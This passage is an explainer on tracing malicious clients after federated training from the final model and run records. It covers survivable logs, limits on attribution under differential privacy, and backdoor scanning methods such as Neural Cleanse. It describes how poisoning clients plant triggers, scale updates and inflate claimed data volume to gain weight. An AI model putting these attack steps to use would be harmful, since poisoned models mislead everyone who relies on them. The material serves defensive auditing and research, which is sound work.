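# Identifying Malicious Clients After Federated Training from the Final Model and Run Records

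## What remains after a federated training run

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each owner, or *client*, may be a phone, a hospital or a company. The client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, called a *client update*. The server averages the updates into a shared *global model*, and the cycle repeats many times. According to *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022), Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, and WeBank uses it to predict credit risk.

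Federated training keeps each client's data private, which also makes misconduct hard to detect. A client can send a harmful update, or one it did no work to produce, and nobody else can inspect the data behind it. If the final model turns out to be faulty, or some clients are suspected of contributing nothing, an auditor has to work backwards from the model and whatever the server recorded.

### One round of federated averaging

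The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the model's parameters, a long vector of numbers $w_t$. It picks a random set of clients $S_t$ and sends each of them $w_t$. Client $k$ splits its $n_k$ training examples into small batches, adjusts the parameters a little after each batch to reduce the model's error, and passes over the whole dataset a fixed number of times. It ends with a local model $w_{t+1}^k$ and reports the difference $g_t^k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The server then computes

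$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, g_t^k .$$

A client with twice as much data therefore gets twice the weight. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$. In the original version, clients send their full local models and the server averages them, which gives the same result.

The example from here on is a run with 100 clients, of which the server picks 10 at random in each of 100 rounds. The server receives 1,000 client updates in all. A client takes part in 10 rounds on average, and by chance alone most clients take part in between 4 and 16. If all clients hold the same amount of data, each update has a weight of one tenth in its round. The *participation log* records which clients took part in each round. It fits in a table of 100 rows and 100 columns, called the participation matrix, with a one for each time a client took part and a zero elsewhere.

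### Organisations and phones

Real runs fall into two types of very different size. In *cross-silo* learning the clients are organisations, usually no more than a hundred, while in *cross-device* learning they are mostly mobile devices and can number in the millions (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022, *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*). Google's production system for Android phones is cross-device. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how its server picks a few hundred phones per round from the tens of thousands that may check in during a given time window.

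The important difference for an auditor is whether clients can be identified. A hospital in a cross-silo run is known by name and takes part in many rounds. A phone may take part in one round and never return, and Google's designers wanted it to participate anonymously, so they ruled out checking who its user is. In such a run, an auditor may be unable to tell which client was responsible for an attack, even with every log intact. The example run is cross-silo in size, and most of what an auditor can hope to do after training applies to that setting.

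Clients also have different kinds of data. If training examples were assigned to clients at random, each client's data would resemble the whole, which statisticians call independent and identically distributed, or IID. Federated data are almost always *non-IID* because each user's phone reflects that user's habits. A model's error on one client's data can be arbitrarily far from its overall error, and an honest client with unusual data sends unusual updates. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) found that their first measure of influence could not distinguish attackers from honest clients with many examples of the class that the attacker wanted the model to output. They had to add a second measure to separate the two groups.

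### What a client can do wrong

*Poisoning* means corrupting the global model through manipulated training data or updates. An *untargeted* attack is meant to make the model misclassify a large share of all inputs. A *targeted* attack is harder to notice because the model gives an attacker-chosen answer on certain inputs and works normally on all others.

The best-known targeted attack is the *backdoor*, which targets any input containing a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. To plant one, the attacker copies the training examples on its clients, inserts the trigger into the copies, relabels them with the answer it wants, and trains on both sets. It may then scale up the update before sending it so that the backdoor survives averaging with updates from honest clients. In one experiment by Jia and colleagues, the trigger phrase "debug FLpoisoning" made a tweet classifier return "negative".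 Some targeted attacks use no trigger. In another experiment, the attackers' clients trained on photographs of unripe bananas labeled "cucumber", and the target inputs were other photographs of unripe bananas.

An attacker can register fake clients or take over genuine ones, and Cao and colleagues allow for both. The two cases can leave identical records. If a log links an update to a hospital's account, the auditor cannot tell from the log whether the hospital or an intruder sent it, and any accusation must reflect that uncertainty.

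A *free-rider* receives the global model without doing the training it claims to have done. For instance, it might return the parameters it received with a little noise added. It wrongs the other clients by benefiting from their work, even if it doesn't damage the model.

### Why the updates are gone

The auditor has no raw data, because federated training is designed to keep it with the clients. They also have no client updates, and usually none of the intermediate global models $w_1, \dots, w_{99}$.

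Some runs use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that reveals to the server only the sum of the clients' updates, once enough of them have arrived. A later search of the server therefore cannot recover any individual update. In a common construction, every pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks like noise, but the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together.

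In other systems, the server saw the updates and deliberately discarded them. McMahan and colleagues wrote at the outset that updates "can (and should) be ephemeral". Discarding them protects privacy, because an update can reveal the data behind it. With a simple model that counts words, the update's non-zero entries show exactly which words a user typed. Bonawitz and colleagues followed the same policy at Google. Their server sums updates in memory and writes nothing about a round to disk until the sum is complete, so that an intruder in the data centre finds no per-device logs to steal.

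Storage cost is the weakest of the usual explanations, at least for small runs. Cao and colleagues estimate that a server training the small image classifier ResNet-20 would need roughly 100 terabytes to keep the updates of a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds. That is about one megabyte per update, so the 1,000 updates of the example run would fit in a gigabyte. For a language model of seven billion parameters at two bytes each, however, a full update takes 14 gigabytes and the same run takes 14 terabytes, which many organisations would hesitate to keep.

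An auditor should still ask whether the system stored results for each device. The system in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) does, which its designers thought tolerable because the devices share only small amounts of information.

Most published defences against poisoning cannot be used without the updates. As Jia and colleagues observe, these defences mainly protect the training phase. Some replace the average in FedAvg with a rule that resists outliers, such as the median of each parameter across the clients. Others compare a client's updates over several rounds and flag the inconsistent ones. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) proposes a newer defence that computes 22 structural features of every incoming update, including its size, direction and concentration in particular layers. It reports an average backdoor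 success rate of 1.51% under this defence, across six kinds of attack. Even the tracing method of Jia and colleagues, which is applied after training, needs updates that the server saved during training.

### The run records

Only the final model and metadata, called the *run records*, remain after training. The records' value as evidence depends on who produced them, because a client that would poison a model would presumably also falsify the records it supplies.

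| Record | Who produces it | Could a client falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Participation log | Server | Not the entries. It can skip rounds or take part under several accounts |
| Training loss and accuracy per round | Clients report, server averages | Yes, its own contribution |
| Accuracy per round on the server's test data | Server | No, except by changing the model itself |
| Claimed data volume | Client | Yes |
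| Time between task and reply | Server's clock | It can delay a reply but cannot backdate one |
| Accounts and certificates | Whoever admits clients to the run | It can use stolen credentials or register more than once |
| IP addresses and connection logs | Server | It can hide behind a proxy |
| Device attestation | The phone's operating system | Hard to forge by design |
| Logs on the client's machine | Client | Yes, entirely |
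| Code and settings of the run | Server | No |

The amount of data a client claims to hold deserves particular suspicion, because the server uses it to weight the client's update in the average. If ten clients in a round of the example run each hold 1,000 examples and one claims 10,000, that client's weight rises from 10% to 10/19, or about 53%. The false claim is part of the attack, and it is also one of the few traces the attack leaves if the server kept the number.

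Network records are most useful against attackers who register many fake clients. Cao and colleagues point out that existing methods for finding these clients use IP addresses, network behaviour and social graphs, where available. This information may be unavailable because FedAvg works without a record of where an update came from, and McMahan and colleagues suggested that clients could send their updates through an anonymising network such as Tor.

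Android's built-in attestation checks that a genuine device is running the genuine app, which makes fake phones harder to pass off. It does not stop someone from using a warehouse of real phones to steer the model, a case that Bonawitz and colleagues mention and leave open. Their account also shows how little identifying information the records of a large phone run can contain. The server logs how many devices it accepted and rejected in each round, how long each phase took, and how much data moved. The phones report their phone model, software version, training time, memory use and errors, without personally identifiable information.

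### What common software logs by default

Smaller runs often use ready-made software, and what an auditor finds depends largely on settings that nobody thought about at the time. Two widely used packages, Flower and NVIDIA FLARE, differ considerably in what they leave behind.

Flower, from the company Flower Labs, leaves few records of a training run. At the default logging level described in Flower's *Configure logging*, its FedAvg routine prints how many clients it sampled in a round, the total it sampled from, and how many results and failures came back. According to Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.fedavg* (2025), it prints a client's ID only when that client's reply contains an error, so the log doesn't identify clients that replied normally, whether honest or dishonest. The same code weights each update by the number of examples the client reports. By default, it selects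 every connected client in every round, so the participation matrix is all ones and can't be used to distinguish clients.

In the training loop in Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.strategy* (2025), each new global model replaces the last, and the run returns the final one with metrics averaged over clients. An operator who wants the intermediate models has to add code to save them. Flower's *Persist the State of the SuperLink* explains that the server process, SuperLink, also keeps its state in memory unless the operator names a database file.

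Flower offers an audit log that records the time, the client's ID, its IP address and the action, which is much of what a participation log needs. But Flower's *Configure Audit Logging* describes it as a feature of the paid Enterprise edition that the operator must switch on. The guide's sample output also includes an ordinary log line with a client's ID, printed when the client fetched its messages. If somebody saved SuperLink's console output, it may show that particular clients were online at particular times, though it will not prove that they trained.

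NVIDIA FLARE leaves more records. Its *Auditing* describes audit files on the server and on every client, with separate files for each training job. Each entry gives the time, the user or task, the job and, where applicable, the ID of the matching event on the other machine. One example records a client receiving a training task. When a job ends, the server moves the job's workspace, including its logs, into job storage, from which an administrator can download it. If the clients also hand over their audit files, an auditor has a fair chance of reconstructing which clients trained in each round.

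NVIDIA FLARE, like Flower, does not keep individual client updates. The code in *Source code for nvflare.app_common.workflows.fedavg* (2023) merges each update into a running average as it arrives, to save memory. It weights updates by the number of training steps, again as reported by the client, although an operator can set an additional weight for each client. FLARE normally saves the global model to disk after every round. In the simplest set-up, every save uses the same filename, so each round overwrites the one before. If the operator configured a separate storage component, whether earlier models survive depends on that component, and an auditor should check it before assuming they are lost.

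### The server's honesty

The server can falsify every record in the table that a client cannot. Reasoning from these records therefore requires assuming that the server ran the reported algorithm, selected clients as reported, and did not edit its logs afterwards. Jia and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both assume that no attacker controls the server. A dishonest operator could plant a backdoor and write a participation log that implicates someone else, and nothing in the final model would contradict the log. The assumption is hardest to justify when the operator is also a participant. In that case, FLARE's matching event IDs offer a partial check, because the clients hold their own records, which an auditor can compare with the server's.

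## What the final model can and cannot reveal about individual clients

An auditor who suspects poisoning has to establish whether the model is poisoned and, separately, which client poisoned it. The final model can provide good evidence of poisoning because a backdoor shows in the model's behaviour. An auditor who finds the trigger can demonstrate the backdoor on many inputs without knowing anything about the clients. However, cryptographers can construct backdoors that no efficient test will find. *Attribution*, or naming the client responsible, is harder because the server has combined many clients' updates into one set of parameters. Even with honest server records, those parameters may be equally consistent with several accounts of what each client did.

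### Exchanging two clients' updates

Suppose clients A, B and C hold equal amounts of data and train a model with two parameters, starting from (0, 0). The task parameter does the model's ordinary work, and the trigger parameter makes it respond to a backdoor trigger. In round 1, A sends (1, 2), B sends (2, 1), and the attacker C sends (0, 9). The new global model is

$$(0,0) + \tfrac{1}{3}\big[(1,2) + (2,1) + (0,9)\big] = (1,4).$$

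Now suppose that B was the attacker and sent (0, 9), while C sent (2, 1). The sum contains the same three vectors in a different order, so the model is again (1, 4). The auditor can see that something pushed up the trigger parameter, but the model is equally consistent with B or C being the attacker. They also cannot tell how many attackers there were, because three clients that each sent (1, 4) would have produced the same model.

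The argument extends to a run of any length. If two clients took part in the same rounds with equal weight, exchanging their updates in round 1 leaves the average unchanged. Every client then starts round 2 from the same parameters as before and can send the same update as before. The two clients' updates can be exchanged again in round 2 and in every later round without changing the final model, the intermediate models or the sums that secure aggregation would have shown the server. Saving the intermediate models and sums would therefore not help to separate these two clients. Unless the auditor has some other reason to suspect one more than the other, both remain equally suspect.

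Unequal weights complicate the exchange slightly. If one client claimed half as much data as the other, it must send an update twice as large to have the same effect. A malicious client can send an update of any size, but an honest client's update might be implausibly large or small in the exchanged version. An auditor who knows the usual size of honest updates can then favour one version over the other.

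Replacing the average with a rule that resists outliers doesn't remove the problem. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, call an algorithm permutation-invariant if shuffling the clients' updates within each round doesn't change its output. Nearly all popular robust rules have this property, including the median of each parameter, the trimmed mean (which drops the largest and smallest values before averaging) and Krum (which selects one update close to most of the others). Karimireddy and colleagues recommend tracking each client over several rounds instead, because an attacker can make small changes that are hidden by the ordinary noise in each round but add up over time. This helps during training, but even their method, which averages each client's updates over time, returns the same final model if two clients swap their entire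 histories.

How many clients are interchangeable depends on how the server chose them. With Flower's defaults, all clients with equal weights are interchangeable. The example run selects clients at random, so the chance that any two have identical participation is only about one in 100,000.

### What breaks the symmetry

Auditors most often tell clients apart by which rounds they took part in. Suppose that only A and C take part in round 2 of the small example. A sends (1, 1) and C sends (1, 9), so the average is (1, 5) and the final model is (2, 9). If the server saved the model after round 1, which was (1, 4), the auditor can subtract it from the final model to recover the average, (1, 5). A and C together therefore contributed 10 to the trigger parameter in round 2. If an honest client never moves that parameter by more than 3, two honest clients could have contributed at most 6, so B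 cannot have been the only attacker.

With only the final model, the auditor cannot rule B out. If A and C were honest, they raised the trigger parameter by at most 3 in round 2, so it must have risen by at least 6 in round 1. B could have caused that rise by sending a trigger value of 12 or more. The participation log still helps the auditor work out how extreme B's update would have to be, but it is much more useful alongside a model from each round.

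The published methods that exploit participation need information from individual rounds. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, treat each round as an equation whose unknowns are the clients' contributions. They identify poisoning clients even under secure aggregation, but they need the global model from every round. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, use the improvement in accuracy after each round to rank clients by the quality of their data. They regard this as a privacy leak and note that the simplest fix is to have every client take part in every round. How far an auditor can narrow down the suspects depends on the rank of the participation matrix.

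Knowledge of a client's data can also break the symmetry. The exchange argument works only if either client could have sent the honest update. If B is a children's hospital and C treats only adults, an honest update learned from children's scans probably came from B rather than C. The same reasoning might suggest a culprit when the poisoned behaviour involves a kind of data that only one client holds.

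That inference is risky because a client can train on data it made up. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, had one client use a pretrained generator to produce synthetic examples of classes that were rare or missing in its own data. The client adjusted these examples until their effect on the model roughly matched the direction and size of recent global updates. Its measured contribution rose substantially, while the measured contributions of most honest clients fell and the model's accuracy held steady. The server in these experiments could evaluate the updates themselves, so an auditor who has only the final model should be even more cautious about matching an effect to a client by the type of data involved.

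Finally, an auditor can recognise a client's contribution in the finished model if they recorded a pattern before training and had the client include it in its updates. Watermarks against free-riders rely on this idea. This method does little to identify a poisoner, since an attacker won't register its poisoned update beforehand.

### The limit set by differential privacy

*Client-level differential privacy* further limits attribution, even when every client has a different participation record. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) analyses the standard method, in which the server shortens any update longer than a threshold $S$. The server then sums the updates, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma S$ to every parameter, and takes the average.

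Two numbers, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) and $\delta$ (delta), describe how strong the resulting guarantee is. Let $M$ be the whole training procedure, including its random choices, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of clients that differ by one client. The procedure satisfies the guarantee if, for every set $R$ of possible final models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in R] + \delta .$$

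An auditor's test divides all possible final models into those that lead to an accusation and those that don't. Let $R$ be the models that lead to an accusation. If the suspect belongs to $D$ but not to $D'$, the left-hand probability is the test's true positive rate and the one on the right is its false positive rate. Therefore

$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta .$$

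*Canaries in the Bank* (2026), an audit of a method for generating synthetic data, applies the same inequality to whole users. The inequality holds for every test, even if the auditor has unlimited computing power and knows all other clients' data.

If the auditor accepts a false positive rate of 1% and delta is negligible, the true positive rate cannot exceed about 2.7% at an epsilon of 1, 7.4% at an epsilon of 2, or 55% at an epsilon of 4. At an epsilon of about 4.6, the limit reaches 100% and no longer constrains the auditor. Delta can matter in small runs because designers often set it a little below one divided by the number of clients. With 100 clients, that is just under 1%, which adds nearly one percentage point to each of these limits.

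### Present or absent, honest or poisoned

These figures measure how well a test can distinguish a run that included a client from a run without it. That comparison suits some free-riders, such as a client that returned the global model unchanged and so sent an update of zero. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to differential privacy, treats replacing a record with zeros as essentially equivalent to removing it.

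The auditor knows that a suspected poisoner took part and wants to know whether its update was honest or poisoned. Removing a client changes the sum of the updates by at most the threshold $S$. Replacing an honest update with a poisoned one that points the opposite way can change the sum by $2S$, which is easier to detect. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, a guarantee of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ for presence or absence implies only a guarantee of $(2\varepsilon, (1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta)$ for replacement. The table shows the highest possible true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% and negligible $\delta$.

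| Epsilon, for presence or absence | Client present or absent | Update poisoned or honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 55% |
| 4 | 55% | No limit |

The limits in the right-hand column are somewhat loose, because calculating the limit for replacement directly can give a tighter result than doubling epsilon. The difference between the columns also appears in experiments. Pradhan and colleagues trained models many times, each time including one of two opposing versions of a record, and tried to tell from the final model which version they had used. In one set-up, they found the parameter that normally changed least during training and made the record push it up or down as far as the threshold allowed. Their tests revealed more than the guarantee for presence or absence would permit, but no more than the guarantee for replacement allows. They used ordinary centralised training,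 but note that the same technique can audit federated training.

An auditor should therefore find out which comparison a stated epsilon refers to, and whether the guarantee protects a whole client or a single training example. Many libraries, including the widely used Opacus, calculate epsilon for presence or absence. Xie and colleagues consider example-level protection better suited to runs between organisations, but it puts no useful limit on attribution because the guarantee weakens as the group of examples grows, and a hospital with 1,000 examples counts as a group of 1,000.

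Small runs often have no client-level differential privacy guarantee. Kerkouche and colleagues point out that with only a handful of companies, the noise required usually causes a serious loss of accuracy. In a run like the example, the exchange argument may therefore limit the auditor more than differential privacy does.

### Colluding clients

The guarantee also weakens for clients that collude. According to Xie and colleagues, a guarantee of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ for one client becomes

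$$\left(k\varepsilon,\; \frac{1-e^{k\varepsilon}}{1-e^{\varepsilon}}\,\delta\right)$$

for a group of $k$. With an epsilon of 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, a test for the presence of three colluding clients can reach a true positive rate of about 20%, and a test for five has no limit. This makes it easier to detect that the group as a whole was there. It doesn't make any one member easier to identify, because the original limit still applies to each client whatever the others do.

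Differential privacy also limits the damage that one client can do. Suppose that honest training would produce a model with a particular backdoor once in a million runs. With an epsilon of 4, a single attacker can raise that chance to at most about 55 in a million, plus delta. Xie and colleagues prove related guarantees against clients that change their data and updates in any way, and find that stronger privacy always improves the guaranteed limit on an attack's success.

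If an auditor finds a clear backdoor in a run with a strong client-level differential privacy guarantee, a single client is unlikely to have planted it alone. Several clients may have colluded, or the server may not have clipped the updates and added noise correctly. This is one of the few cases where the final model alone gives some information about the number of attackers.

### When the auditor knows who took part

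Many calculations of epsilon assume that nobody knows which clients the server picked in each round. *Federated f-Differential Privacy* (2021) explains that a client has perfect privacy in any round for which the server didn't pick it. Uncertainty about the selection therefore strengthens the privacy guarantee.

To see by how much, take a run with a single round in which each client takes part independently with probability $q$. Let $p$ be the probability that a test leads to an accusation when the suspect is absent. If the suspect takes part, that probability is at most $e^{\varepsilon}p$, ignoring delta. If the server doesn't pick it, the probability is still $p$. For an observer who does not know which of these happened, the overall probability is at most

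$$(1-q)\,p + q\,e^{\varepsilon}p = \big[1 + q\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\big]\,p .$$

With $q = 0.1$ and an epsilon of 4, the factor in brackets is about 6.4, so at a false positive rate of 1%, the outside observer's true positive rate cannot exceed 6.4%.

If an auditor has the participation log and it shows that the suspect took part, the factor is $e^4$ and the limit is 55%. The auditor must then recalculate epsilon for the rounds in which the suspect was present, without counting the benefit of secret sampling, because the published value would make the evidence look more limited than it is.

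Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz (2022), in *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning*, show that even without a log, the output of training may reveal with high confidence which clients the server picked when clients hold large datasets. They still find that random participation gives better privacy than sampling only within each client's data.

### How much of one update survives

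The inequality also gives a lower bound on epsilon from a test's measured error rates. If a test recognises half of all planted updates with a false positive rate of 1%, epsilon must be at least the natural logarithm of 50, or about 3.9, ignoring delta and sampling error. Researchers use this bound to measure how visible a single contribution is.

In *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) added 1,000 artificial clients, called canaries, to a federated training run with 341,000 real clients. The run trained a word-prediction model with 4.1 million parameters on Stack Overflow posts, over 2,048 rounds with 167 clients each. Every real client took part once. Each canary sent a random vector, scaled to the maximum length the server allowed.

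After training, Andrew and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between each canary's vector and the final model. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random vector that played no part in training has a cosine close to zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Here the standard deviation is about 0.0005, so even a very small alignment can be evidence that the canary took part. The researchers estimated epsilon from the difference between the distribution of the canaries' cosines and that of the unused vectors. For comparison, they repeated the measurement using the change in the global model in every round.

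| Noise, relative to maximum update length | Calculated epsilon | Estimate from every round | Estimate from final model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 |

The calculated values assume that the adversary knows which round the client took part in, so they suit an auditor who has a participation log. When every round is available, the estimates at low noise are close to or above the calculated values, but they are far lower when only the final model is available. At a false positive rate of 1%, an estimate of 1.97 corresponds to a true positive rate of at most 7.2%, and an estimate of 0.57 to at most 1.8%.

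Accumulated noise explains much of this difference. At the noise level of 0.0496, one round's noise in the canary's direction has a standard deviation of about 5% of the canary's length, so the canary stands out by about 20 standard deviations in its own round. The final model contains the noise from all 2,048 rounds. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so this total is about 45 times as large as one round's noise. In the final model, the canary stands out by less than half a standard deviation. A test with a false positive rate of 1% would catch only about 3% of such canaries, and this estimate ignores the honest updates that obscure them further.

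Without added noise, a planted update remains fairly visible. The estimate of 4.60 is close to an epsilon of 5, which Andrew and colleagues note could let an attacker go from a 10% suspicion that someone took part to 94% certainty. They found a similar pattern with a handwriting-recognition model trained on data from 3,383 people. Without noise, the estimate from the final model was 5.72. With moderate noise, the estimate was 1.20 from the final model and 17.9 from every round.

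Repeated participation makes a client more visible. When Andrew and colleagues let each canary take part two, four or eight times instead of once, the estimates rose sharply. This matters for the example run, where a client takes part in about 10 rounds. But a canary sends the same vector each time, whereas an ordinary client's updates change as the model learns, so less of their effect may accumulate in one direction. An attacker that keeps reinforcing the same backdoor probably falls between the two.

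Later work has improved these measurements, mainly for auditors who can observe training. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) measure how far each training step moves the model in a canary's direction and add up the results. Adding them up helps because the canary's effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random noise grows only with its square root. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, with a theoretical epsilon of 8, their method showed that the actual value was at least about 6.7, compared with lower bounds of about 4.7 and 3.3 from two earlier methods. All of these results required the noisy update from every step, which an auditor who arrives after training does not have.

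The 2025 experiments by Pradhan and colleagues show that a final model can sometimes reveal more than Andrew and colleagues' estimates suggest. Pradhan and colleagues placed their mark in a parameter that the rest of the training hardly changed, so unrelated changes obscured it less than they would obscure a random vector spread over all the parameters. Andrew and colleagues warn that their estimates are not formal limits, because a better test might detect more.

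In all of these experiments, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Even in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), where the auditor sees only the finished model, the auditor chooses the planted examples before training and leaves a random half of them out for comparison. An auditor investigating a real attack has no record of the suspect's update, and so has no vector to compare with the final model. They might find a trigger and show that the backdoor works, but they couldn't measure one client's contribution to it unless they could recreate what that client sent.

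## Testing the final model for poisoning

An auditor testing the final model for poisoning should first measure its accuracy, which takes little computing time, then investigate any reported errors, and only then scan for backdoors. Scanning takes the most computing time, and its results are the easiest to misread.

### Comparing accuracy

The auditor needs a reference model and labelled test data that no suspect supplied, such as the server's own test set. The reference can be an earlier version of the model or one trained on public data with the same code. Overall accuracy should reveal an untargeted attack, but damage to a single class is easier to miss. With ten equally large classes, a fall from 90% to 80% in one of them lowers overall accuracy by only one point, so the auditor should compare each class separately.

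Small test sets make that comparison unreliable. If two models are both truly 90% accurate and there are 100 test images per class, the measured difference for one class has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. At least one of ten classes will then look 8 or 9 points worse by chance about one time in five. With 1,000 images per class, a drop of just under 3 points is equally likely. A real drop can also have an innocent cause, such as the departure halfway through the run of the hospital with most of the cases of a rare disease.

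A backdoored model usually passes a test of its accuracy on ordinary data. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) trained image classifiers with an increasingly visible trigger. The share of triggered images that fooled the classifier rose from 88% to 100%, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 91.2% and 91.5%. Checking whether the model's errors lean towards one class is also unreliable. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues found that this check consistently failed on one of their backdoored models, a traffic sign classifier.

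### Examining a reported error

A user's report can give the auditor an actual triggered input, so the auditor doesn't have to guess one. The auditor first confirms that the final model makes the reported error, then covers different parts of the input to find which part causes it. If a small patch is responsible, the auditor pastes it onto images from other classes that the model normally classifies correctly. If the patch is a backdoor trigger, the model should assign most of these images to the same wrong class.

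This also guards against false reports. Anyone with a copy of an honest model can alter an image until the model misreads it, but Wang and colleagues note that the same alteration doesn't work on other images.

The auditor should paste other patches of the same size in the same place for comparison, because covering part of an object can itself cause errors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment from a research programme run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Small patches of random noise on a traffic sign almost always fooled the models on fewer than 10% of images, but plain black patches sometimes fooled them on considerably more. The evaluators also designed patches to fool each model. After they excluded patches that reproduced a planted trigger, no small patch on a sign succeeded more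 than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

Pasting patches onto images doesn't help if the attack has no trigger, as when a model learned to classify unripe bananas as cucumbers. The auditor then needs more inputs of the same kind, in this case more images of unripe bananas. If the model misclassifies most of them in the same way, it has learned a general error about that group, though not necessarily from an attacker.

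For models that write text or code, an auditor can search for a repeated pattern in the output. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to summarise a reported piece of malicious code as a "fingerprint" that records the type of flaw and its underlying logic, ignoring details such as variable names. It then matches the fingerprint against the training data, which a federated auditor doesn't have. The auditor could still use the fingerprint to recognise the same flaw in the model's answers to other prompts. The paper assumes that reports are honest and caused by backdoors, but acknowledges that unbalanced training data can also produce them.

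### Reconstructing a trigger

Without a reported input, the auditor has to search for a trigger. The standard method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues designed for someone who has a trained model and a set of correctly labelled inputs. It relies on the fact that a backdoor reduces the change needed to misclassify an input. Getting a model to classify images of every other class as, say, "airplane" normally takes large changes to the images, but if the model has a backdoor to "airplane", a change no bigger than the trigger is enough.

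For each class $t$, the auditor looks for the smallest patch that makes the model answer $t$. Let $x$ be an image, $\Delta$ a pattern of colours, and $m$ a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Where the mask is 0 the image stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. The auditor solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 ,$$

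where $f$ is the model, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the sum covers clean images from all classes except $t$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model confidently answers $t$. The last term adds up the mask values, which roughly counts the replaced pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours a small patch.

The auditor starts from an arbitrary mask and pattern, calculates how a slight change to each value would affect the total, and adjusts all the values to lower it. Repeating this many times, with the model's parameters fixed, produces one candidate trigger. The auditor repeats the search for every class and compares the triggers' sizes. An abnormally small trigger suggests a backdoor to its class.

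To decide what counts as abnormal, the auditor uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. This is the median distance between the sizes and their own median. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the resulting anomaly index as

$$\text{index} = \frac{|\,\text{smallest size} - \text{median size}\,|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}} .$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Suppose the search on a ten-class model gives these sizes, in pixels:

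| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 66 | 58 | 72 | 12 | 64 | 76 | 60 | 70 | 62 | 68 |
| Distance from median | 1 | 7 | 7 | 53 | 1 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The median size is 65 and the median distance is 5, so the denominator is about 7.4. Class 3 has an index of 53/7.4, or about 7.1. This exceeds the usual threshold of 2, so the auditor flags class 3 as the probable target. An index based on the mean and standard deviation would be only 2.7, because class 3's very small value lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

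*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) describes an index above 2 as a 95% chance that the model is an outlier, which overstates the evidence. In this example, any class with a size below about 50 pixels would cross the threshold, although 50 is not much less than 65. If the sizes of a clean model followed a normal distribution, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. With ten independent classes, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 21%, and with 40 classes about 60%. Real sizes are neither exactly normal nor independent, but an index just over 2 is weak evidence of poisoning, especially for a model with many classes.

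The clean images can come from outside the original task. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) uses unrelated images to reconstruct triggers in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It recommends at least 1,000 images. The reconstructed triggers were 5–10% less effective with 500 images and 50–60% less effective with 100.

### Scanning without clean data

Maximum margin backdoor detection (MMBD) needs no images. Yang and colleagues explain that it builds an input from scratch for each class, adjusting the pixels to maximise the *margin*, which is the model's raw score for that class minus its highest score for any other class. The resulting input need not look like anything recognisable. Models tend to overfit to a backdoor trigger, so the target class should reach an unusually large margin. Since the method doesn't assume the trigger is a small patch, it can in principle find triggers that cover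 the whole image.

The auditor again has to judge whether the largest value is abnormal. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a scanner for language models that classify text, uses a rule that allows for the number of classes. It fits a distribution $G$ to the margins of all $K$ classes except the largest, $\mu^*$, and calculates

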